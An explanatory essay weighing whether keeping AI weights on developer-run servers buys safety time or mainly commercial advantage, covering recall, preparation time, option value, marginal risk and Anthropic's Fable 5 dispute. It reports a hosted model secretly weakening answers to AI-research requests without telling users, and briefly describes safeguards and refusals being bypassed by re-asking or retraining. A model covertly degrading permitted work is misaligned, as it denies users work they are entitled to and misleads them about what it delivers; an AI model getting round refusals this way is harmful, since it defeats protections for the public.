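# Whether hosted custody of AI models buys safety time or mainly commercial advantage

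## What hosting a model lets its developer take back

Hosted custody means keeping an AI model on machines its developer controls, so that other people can use it only through a service. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their strongest models this way. Defenders argue that custody lets developers fix, restrict or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Critics reply that rivals soon have something equivalent, so custody mostly protects revenue. Much of the dispute is about what a host can do after release and how long those actions make a difference.

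### Weights, hosting and open release

A model like those behind Claude and ChatGPT consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly has the model predict text or attempt tasks, measures how far off it was, and adjusts the weights. Jeffrey Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, calls the weights "the encoded knowledge the model learned during training". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying its weights costs almost nothing.

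Developers choose how much access to a model they give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, orders the options from most closed to most open. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Next, they can use it through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning train it a little more for a special purpose, without releasing the weights. In an open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, anyone may download the weights. A few developers also publish the training code and data.

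Whether a developer can recall a model depends mainly on whether people can download it. When people only rent a model, every request goes to a machine run by the developer or its cloud partner, which can refuse it. Someone running a downloaded copy sends no requests to anyone. Many people call downloadable models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most developers withhold the training data and some attach restrictive licences. Such a licence hardly helps with recall, because even if it forbids a use, the developer still cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's computer.

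People who download a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Most individuals can't afford that, but a government easily can. Renting machines by the hour is cheaper, and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

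One attraction of open release is that nobody can take the model back. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a business building on open weights has a model its supplier cannot change or retire, and can keep its data on its own premises. The developer of a hosted model can change it without notice, which allows it to repair a dangerous model but also to alter a product its customers were happy with.

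### From watching to withdrawal

The vocabulary for these powers comes largely from cybersecurity, where organisations plan in advance for things going wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted that practice to AI and sorted a host's options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, limiting its features, limiting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. They confined the scheme to models whose developer, or another party upstream of the users, controls access. They judged the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models.

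Monitoring is the mildest measure a host can take. It changes nothing by itself, but the more targeted measures depend on it. Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company admits that the policy "carries real costs" with customers, some of whom presumably would rather nobody kept their data.

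A developer that hosts its model can also ban accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures are a poor measure of danger averted, because the company can ban people for breaking any of its terms, including its rule about which countries it serves. Bans also miss people who use someone else's credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who stole a company's API key, which works much like a password, and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks.

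A host can also make a model less useful for harm without closing anyone's account. It can cap requests per hour, limit how much text the model takes in at once, or cut off its web access. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A company raises its hourly limit, which lets users run the model continuously as an autonomous agent, and one group uses such agents to attack a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

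A more selective measure is to add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier against their technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops that technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming work. The measure is distinctive because the host installs the classifier once, and it then screens requests and answers for every user.

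Restricting a model to vetted users is a still stronger measure. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use but gave Claude Mythos 5, which is built on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A host can impose this restriction at launch, or later by removing customers it hasn't approved.

A developer that hosts its model can also roll back an update, restoring the previous version. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each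 conversation, as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The fault was visible to users, and the company fully reversed the update less than a week after first releasing it.

Finally, a developer can withdraw a model it hosts. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June 2026, on a US government order, and restored general access to Fable 5 within three weeks. A host can go further and delete the weights.

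O'Brien and colleagues argue that Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone had yet built anything on them. Once hospitals, power companies or thousands of software firms rely on a model, shutting it down breaks their systems, sends customers to competitors and in some industries could lead to deaths. They recommend fallback arrangements and advance agreement with customers, which would help. Still, withdrawal becomes more disruptive the longer a model has been in use, and some harms take a long time to appear.

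A developer that has published its weights can take back very little. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove the model, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it and pass it on. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people switch. Before release, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove the refusals with further training. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking exercises, the testers got past the refusals without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

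### What no recall can reach

Every power on that list acts on requests the host has yet to answer. None of them reaches an answer already given.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* recounts how a single subscriber used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards across all three of Mali's mobile operators. Anthropic took him to be a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. It banned his account, but the platform kept running because the finished software and the other models it used were on local machines.

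The ban may have stopped Claude from improving the platform, but it could not recall the code or keep the operators from running it with another model. The code would still have been in Bamako even if no other capable model had existed. Catching the consultant on his first day might not have stopped him either, because he could have started again on an open-weight model. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told reporters that the company has seen some actors do this when its safeguards or enforcement got in their way, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

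Hosting a model also doesn't let its developer recover stolen data. In one of the intrusions that Anthropic traced to users of Claude, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to force a ransom payment. If a thief takes the model's weights, the host cannot shut off the thief's copy. If a rival has trained its own model on the original's answers, a practice known as distillation, withdrawing the original does not affect the rival's model.

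### Recall window and preparation time

Recall is useful only for a limited time, because the consultant's second option is to start again elsewhere. An uncontrolled equivalent is a model with about the same relevant ability that no one can withdraw, usually because its weights are public. The lag is the time between a hosted model's release and when an uncontrolled equivalent arrives. Defenders of custody often say that the lag "buys time", which can mean two quite different things.

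One benefit of hosting is time in which recalling a model still works. If a host discovers that its model helps people break into hospitals and withdraws it before an equivalent exists, would-be attackers lose the help. If an equivalent is already available, they can switch to it. The recall window is the part of the lag that remains after the host has noticed a harm and acted on it.

The other is preparation time, when people outside the company can build defences before the ability becomes available to everyone. AISI uses the term for the months in which security teams with access to the best hosted models can find and repair weaknesses. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls much the same interval an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that the first model to reach a given level of skill is enormously expensive, but matching that level rapidly gets cheaper.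 Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip. Trying to keep a fixed ability out of circulation permanently therefore becomes more intrusive and less effective every year. Toner would rather use the interval to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security.

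She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of the ability, which hosting does. The other is to forecast the ability earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. If the forecast is clear, the buffer begins before any release.

Some simple bookkeeping keeps the two apart. It is this reference's own simplification and comes from none of the works above. Let L be the lag, D the delay between release and the moment when the host has noticed a harm and acted on it, and W any warning that defenders get before release. Then:

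recall window = max(0, L − D)

preparation time = L + W

Suppose an equivalent arrives after five months, within the four-to-seven-month range that AISI measured for hacking skills in 2026. If the host notices a fault and acts on it after one month, the recall window is four months. If it takes eight months, the window is zero. The host can still withdraw its model, but the ability has been freely available for three months. Preparation time is five months in both cases, or seven if the developer gave two months' warning. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, L is zero, there is no recall window, and defenders have only the warning period to prepare.

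So a host that never withdraws a model still provides preparation time by not publishing the weights. A developer that kept its weights private for a year and then released them would also provide it, provided nobody else released comparable weights first. Preparation time is therefore a reason to delay release, but only the recall window is a reason to keep the power to withdraw a model. The two can also conflict, because withdrawing a model takes it from defenders too, unless the host keeps them on a list of approved users.

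These calculations leave out a lot. Other models match a hosted model one ability at a time, so a single model has several lags. Preparation time counts calendar months, whether or not anyone uses them to fix anything. The recall window protects for its full length only if other hosts also restrict comparable models, since an attacker can rent a model from a competitor as easily as download one.

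The largest assumption is that the harm comes from an ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, that an equivalent model would share. Some harms come instead from a disposition, a lasting tendency in how one model behaves. GPT-4o's flattery was a disposition, and OpenAI's rollback would have helped ChatGPT's users however many open-weight models were equally capable. Withdrawing a model with a fault like that still helps after a rival catches up. Toner limits her own argument in a similar way. It concerns people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against systems that escape human control.

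How large are the recall window and the preparation time in practice, and who benefits from them?

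## The case that custody buys safety time

Defenders of hosted custody argue that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, while a developer that hosts a model can still publish them later. The dispute became public in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, responded with a joint letter asking the US government to leave open weights unrestricted. Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He still opposed banning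 American businesses from using open-weight models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Anthropic's word alone is weak evidence because it sells access to hosted models, but OpenAI conceded the same point in 2025 about open-weight models it was itself releasing. It wrote that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm, and that it would have no way to add protections or "to revoke access". AISI, which sells no models, wrote in 2026 that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

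The full argument needs two more premises. One is that people often discover a model's dangerous abilities and faults only after release. The other is that the host's ability to act on what people learn later is worth having even if the host rarely uses it.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) called this practice "structured access." Model weights are information that people can copy, but they are also a tool when run on the right computer. Hosting lets people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the information, as publishing would. Shevlane argued that publishing a model with part of the information withheld is a poor substitute, because nobody can find an amount to withhold that prevents harmful uses but still allows good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers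 were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, and the others could do nothing with it.

He added that people cannot take back information once they have shared it. This matters because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and can change after release, for example when someone builds a complementary tool.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that open release has no "undo" function, since people who want to exploit a flaw have every reason to ignore a repaired version. They did not think the models of 2023 had reached the threshold for the most extreme harms, but they expected some later models to be too risky to publish "at least initially". They thought these might become safe to publish once society was more resilient and safeguards had improved, so their argument was largely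 for delay.

Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and acknowledged that OpenAI had hosted its GPT-3 models partly for commercial reasons. He answered that publishing weights gives each person freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. Somebody has to govern access for the public to have that say, and he suggested government standards or a shared hosting organisation. The safety argument doesn't depend on the custodian being the company that profits from the model, which limits how far it can justify present arrangements, where the custodian usually is that company.

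### How permanent, and how surprising?

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. The losses relevant to the claim that publication is irreversible are therefore those that a recall could have prevented.

Published copies of a model's weights are permanent, but another developer might have released a model with the same ability anyway. If that release would have come five months later, publishing the weights gives up five months of control over the ability. AISI's "permanently" is accurate for the copies, but it overstates what the developer loses when an equivalent model is coming.

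Hosting can also lead to irreversible changes. Schools that reorganise their teaching around a hosted model may be unable to go back even after they learn that it harms students. The developer can switch the model off but can't restore the old lessons. Delay can also gradually reduce an action's benefits or miss a window of opportunity altogether, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes. One example is research that can't be done without the weights.

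There is good evidence that faults and weak safeguards surface late. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery only after releasing the update, and Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards after its launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that new abilities are unpredictable and that researchers don't understand enough about how models work, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

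The value of recall is more mixed for dangerous abilities, because developers test for some of them before release. Toner cites OpenAI's safety document for its research tool Deep Research, which warned that the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A developer that knows this before release already has a reason not to publish the weights, whatever it may learn later. Recall is most useful against dangers that testing misses, some of which may appear long after release. Toner raises the possibility that someone develops a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

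### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop a wild area when its worth is uncertain and development is irreversible. Preserving the area has extra value if people might learn more later, which they called quasi-option value.

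Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restated the argument with two periods. In slightly changed notation, developing now brings a certain benefit B. In the next period development brings either a gain G, with probability p, or a loss K. Someone who develops now gets B and then whichever outcome follows:

develop now = B + pG − (1 − p)K

Someone who waits gives up B, learns which case holds, and develops only if the news is good:

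wait = pG

Waiting is therefore better when (1 − p)K is greater than B. The later gain G doesn't affect the comparison because it is available either way. For AI weights, B is what the public gains from having them now instead of later, and K is the harm a host could have stopped by withdrawing the model.

A planner who forgets that more information is coming will compare only average outcomes and lean too far towards developing. But waiting isn't always better. Arrow and Fisher were explicit that irreversibility only lowers the benefits of developing, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

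This argument depends on learning something in time. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that in a choice between full development and none, the value of the option cannot exceed the value of the information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Even when people do learn, the option's value is not always large. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality at an Iowa lake, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement. There seems to be no comparable measurement for AI.

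Fisher and Hanemann also distinguished information that arrives without development from information that only development produces. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether oil is there, whereas biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. If only development produces the information, the case for some development is stronger, although a small amount may be enough.

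### Learning about AI while adopting it

Two economic studies of AI disagree on this point. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that people learn about harms simply as time passes. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely, so it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

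Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries that have adopted the new technology cannot abandon it. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. They also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

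Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology. The more widely they adopt it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. If adoption is reversible, this favours faster adoption, because a planner can stop once harm appears.

Some invented numbers show how much reversibility matters in Gans's setting. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the harm costs 4 per period if it exists, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt if the chance of harm were below 25%. One who can learn and reverse course would adopt fully with a chance of harm up to about 39%. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the start makes sense only up to about 15%. (Gans's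 draft has a minus sign in its formula for the reversible case where its own payoffs give a plus. The 39% uses the plus.)

Neither study deals with publishing weights, so applying them to custody requires an inference. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for caution depends entirely on the chance that users cannot switch back, while Gans's case for speed assumes that it is possible to stop. Reversibility is valuable in both, and hosting provides some of it. A host that follows Gans would release its model widely through a service, monitor the effects and withdraw it if necessary.

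The same reasoning partly supports open weights. If people learn about a model by using and examining it, publishing its weights may help them learn faster. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Hosting preserves the power to act when problems are found, but it may delay finding them unless the host gives outside researchers enough access to look.

### What the option is worth

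A small calculation can set the value of recall against the benefits of openness. As before, L is the lag and D is the time the host takes to notice a harm and act. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious problem nobody foresaw, h the harm that problem would cause each month, and b the monthly public benefit of open weights that hosting cannot provide, such as private use and independent research. Then:

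value of recall = p × h × max(0, L − D)

benefits forgone = b × L

Both stop at L, because after that someone else's public weights provide the benefits and spread the harm. The table's values of 1 for b, 10% for p and 20 for h are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Lag (months) | Time to notice and act (months) | Value of recall | Benefits forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
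| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 18 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

With a five-month lag, recall is worthwhile only if the host acts within two and a half months. Even if it acts after one month, the chance of a serious problem must be at least 6.25%. A host that takes eight months gets no benefit from recall, because the lag ends before it learns anything. A one-year lag would give that host some time in which recall could help, but not enough to make it worthwhile on these numbers.

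More alarming assumptions could easily reverse the unfavourable results, except where the recall window is zero, since no value of h would change the result there. The calculation also favours custody by assuming that recall stops all further harm, does not disadvantage legitimate users and leaves attackers with no other host.

Custody also gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose each month before the ability becomes public lets them prevent harm worth 0.5. Five months of custody then yield 2.5, whether or not anyone recalls the model. That makes custody the better choice in the three-month case (6.5 against 5), but not in the eight-month case. To justify custody, a host that never manages a useful recall has to show that a month of preparation is worth more than a month of openness.

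### Containing an ability or delaying it

Some advocates want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious people indefinitely, rather than only delay their access. Toner credits Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang with the clearest statement of this view. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards, so custody would be one of several lasting controls.

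Toner accepts nearly all of the reasoning behind such proposals. The argument is that AI is improving at programming and science, and at some point could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Enough people want to do such things that someone will try, and society currently cannot reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the danger.

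She objects that the cost of matching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. A government that only wants to watch the most advanced systems can focus on the few developers with huge computing clusters, but one that wants to stop novices from making smallpox has to control everything that could help them. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

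Toner is equally critical of open-source advocates who argue only that containment would fail, since its failure would not stop the attacks. She therefore emphasises the adaptation buffer, the period when society knows roughly what is coming and can prepare. She calls the present practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later "valuable" because it provides this time. She supports custody as a temporary source of friction, and her argument gives no reason to restrict access to a capability once the defences are ready.

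Some people expect the best models to provide the defence by themselves, since whoever holds them can always outmatch older ones. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner*, Toner said this could work to some extent, but she doubted the timing because a teenager in a basement can use a new model almost at once, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to update very old code on complicated schedules. She expects a dangerous transition period even if AI eventually favours defenders, and she accepts that the buffer may be too short to avoid catastrophic attacks.

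*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) classifies what people could do with the time. It describes a chain that runs from developing an AI ability to its spread, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Hosting a model is a way to control the spread. Adaptation deals with the later steps, assuming the ability has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. If a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords, for example, the company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who may open sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in and sells weapon designs to a foreign state, false documents planted among the real ones may limit the damage.

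Bernardi and colleagues share Toner's view that control over abilities weakens as costs fall. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate they cite, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. But they don't expect adaptation to happen on its own. Fewer pedestrians die on British roads partly because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns, not only because people became more careful. Hosting a model for another six months protects people from its eventual spread only if someone does similar work to prepare for it. Much of that work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, doesn't require access to the model.

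Adaptation also makes recall less valuable. Gans finds that when people learn about harms through use and can reverse course, reducing a harm's damage in advance makes finding it early less valuable. A hospital that can restore its systems within an hour benefits less from the withdrawal of a model that helps people attack it.

Testing that predicts dangers better before release strengthens the case for using custody to impose a planned delay, because defenders can prepare only for dangers that someone has described to them. It also weakens the case for an indefinite power to withdraw the model, because recall is most valuable when a danger takes everyone by surprise.

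## The case that custody mainly buys commercial advantage

Critics of hosted custody mostly accept that nobody can take published weights back. They think this matters less than defenders suppose, because another developer will soon publish something comparable, and after that, withdrawing a hosted model only sends determined users elsewhere. Until then, the host sells a scarce product, so it has a financial reason to describe exclusivity as safety. It also gains a lot of say over who may use the best AI and for what. In July 2026 some observers accused Anthropic of favouring a ban on Chinese open-weight models to protect its own sales, PPC Land reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied it.

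Each step of this argument needs its own evidence, because the lag can be short even if no one has a bad motive, and a company can profit from a measure that also protects people.

### An equivalent is coming anyway

Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing AI models, made the argument in 2024 when a US federal agency requested comments on models with widely available weights. It wrote that open models of comparable ability had followed all the recent prominent closed ones. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 through an API in 2021, and in 2022 the research project BigScience and Meta released the weights of their comparable models, BLOOM and OPT. The software company Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive model for about $10 million, far less than the first closed products cost. Hugging Face concluded that neither cost nor trade secrets would keep the top models exclusive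 to the companies that then had them.

It also gave a reason to doubt that hosts would use their power to withdraw models. A company can delete a model it hosts, but once that model is part of a popular commercial product, the cost may deter the company. None of the withdrawals described earlier is a good test of this. Hardly anyone relied on Tay or Galactica, OpenAI had an older GPT-4o to fall back on, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because the government ordered it to.

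Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more recent version of the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They mainly oppose government enforcement of scarcity. They argue that it would require restricting open weights and even API access to capable models, and that it could still fail if a single discovery made training cheaper. They would rather spend money on protecting schools, hospitals and power grids, which helps wherever an attack comes from.

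A company that keeps its own weights private does not restrict anyone else's in this way. The essay is therefore a better argument against relying on custody than against practising it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run.

### Marginal risk

Publishing a model's weights adds little danger if an equivalent already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which assesses a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines, ordinary software and models in circulation. A study that shows only that a model can write a convincing scam email does not measure marginal risk, since people could write such emails before.

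Their framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and how, then estimates how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For scam emails, this would mean asking whether criminals can already write convincing messages without open models, and whether spam filters catch a message regardless of who wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to published work on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research of the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Because that finding concerned missing evidence in 2024, when models were much weaker, it does not prove that the risk is small now.

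Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, uses the same comparison to decide when a government should block a release. In *Responsibility follows control* he calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting open weights. But he would require clear evidence that a release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move access to another country. He counts mass casualties or something comparable as catastrophic, but not fraud or ordinary product failure. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that threshold, although he thought one eventually would.

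A comparison that includes closed models can leave out the value of being able to recall a model. Suppose a hosted model can help someone attack a hospital, and another developer is about to publish the weights of an equally capable one. The marginal risk of publishing looks small, because anyone who can get past the host's safeguards already has that help. But until the weights are published, the host can still withdraw its model and leave attackers with nothing as good. Publication removes that option, and an assessment of risk at a single date doesn't count the loss. Kapoor and colleagues did list the inability to rescind access among the distinctive properties of open models, but an analyst has to include it in the comparison.

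The baseline for measuring marginal risk also shifts with each release. If each new open model makes an attack 10% easier than it is with the tools already in circulation, developers can truthfully report a low marginal risk each time, yet ten releases make the attack about 2.6 times as easy.

Hugging Face gave more useful conditions for comparing open and hosted models. Open weights can be riskier when attackers need kinds of fine-tuning that the host doesn't offer, when software can easily recognise malicious content, and when the host's safeguards withstand simple evasion. If those safeguards fail, hosting provides little more protection than an open release. In 2024 Hugging Face could cite published techniques for evading them. Anthropic's June 2026 classifier succeeded against one known technique more than 99% of the time, which suggests that hosts have improved, although that figure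 doesn't measure success against techniques nobody has yet reported.

### What the delay is worth

A few months of exclusivity can be worth billions. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. One investor expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving the hardest 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. This forecast is a guess, but it explains why a host would want its best model to have no free equivalent. Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations that depended on frontier AI staying scarce.

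No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly a model's price premium disappears. The closest figure comes from PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, which estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves every six to 12 months. The analyst thought the costs of switching supplier last longer, because customers build Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into the way they test and release software.

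A rough calculation shows the amounts involved. Let R be the extra revenue per month that a host earns at launch because nobody else can offer the model, H the half-life of that premium, and L the lag. Then:

revenue from exclusivity = R × (H ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−L/H))

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a tenth of that revenue (an invented share) depends on exclusivity and fades at PitchBook's rate, five months of custody would bring in about $2.1 billion with a six-month half-life, or $2.4 billion with a 12-month one. Many customers would keep paying Anthropic even if its weights were public, because running a large model takes expensive hardware, but competitors could rent them the same model for less.

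Custody also produces income much more dependably than it allows recalls. The host earns its premium from the first day, whether or not it ever notices a fault. If the lag is five months and the company takes eight months to find a problem, it gets all of the revenue but no recall window, and customers who find switching difficult keep paying after the lag ends.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unusually open about the role of revenue. In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He added that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's income, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that more advanced systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open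 source". Meta still signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights. Even the best-known corporate advocate of openness, then, now supports it as a policy while reserving the right to keep particular models closed.

Hosts gave up little by signing that letter. Google and OpenAI both signed it while still depending on closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as left alone in defending a business model that all three share, and reported that its positions had strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners. A company interested only in money might have signed too. Nvidia, the letter's leading sponsor, had its own reasons to support it, since people run both open and closed models on its chips. Its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet.

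### Fable 5's limits on AI research

The episode that most damaged trust in hosts' motives began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. The model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, included a paragraph on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When Anthropic's systems detected such a request, they would weaken the model's answer without telling the user. For requests in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, users saw a notice that an older model had taken over.

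*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company defended the limits as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

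Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and let the company launch sooner. This engineering reason is believable, but it also means that Anthropic chose concealment partly to release a product sooner. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal. Anthropic kept it, and flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8.

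The apology addressed the secrecy but not the more serious objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for frontier AI research while hindering others. If AI-assisted AI research is dangerous, a limit that exempts the leading developer does little to slow frontier research, and it widens that developer's lead. Anthropic could answer that it is more careful than the people it restricts. That would be a safety reason, but outsiders would have to trust the company's judgement of itself, and the restriction makes no exception for careful rivals or academic researchers.

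### Terms, releases and redactions

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's have a similar rule. These clauses apply whether or not the competing model is dangerous, although there is a safety case for some such rule, because training on a model's outputs (distillation) can produce a copy without the original's safeguards. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 also barred people from using outputs to improve other large language models. Meta had published the weights and could not recall them, so the restriction can't have been meant to keep the models recallable.

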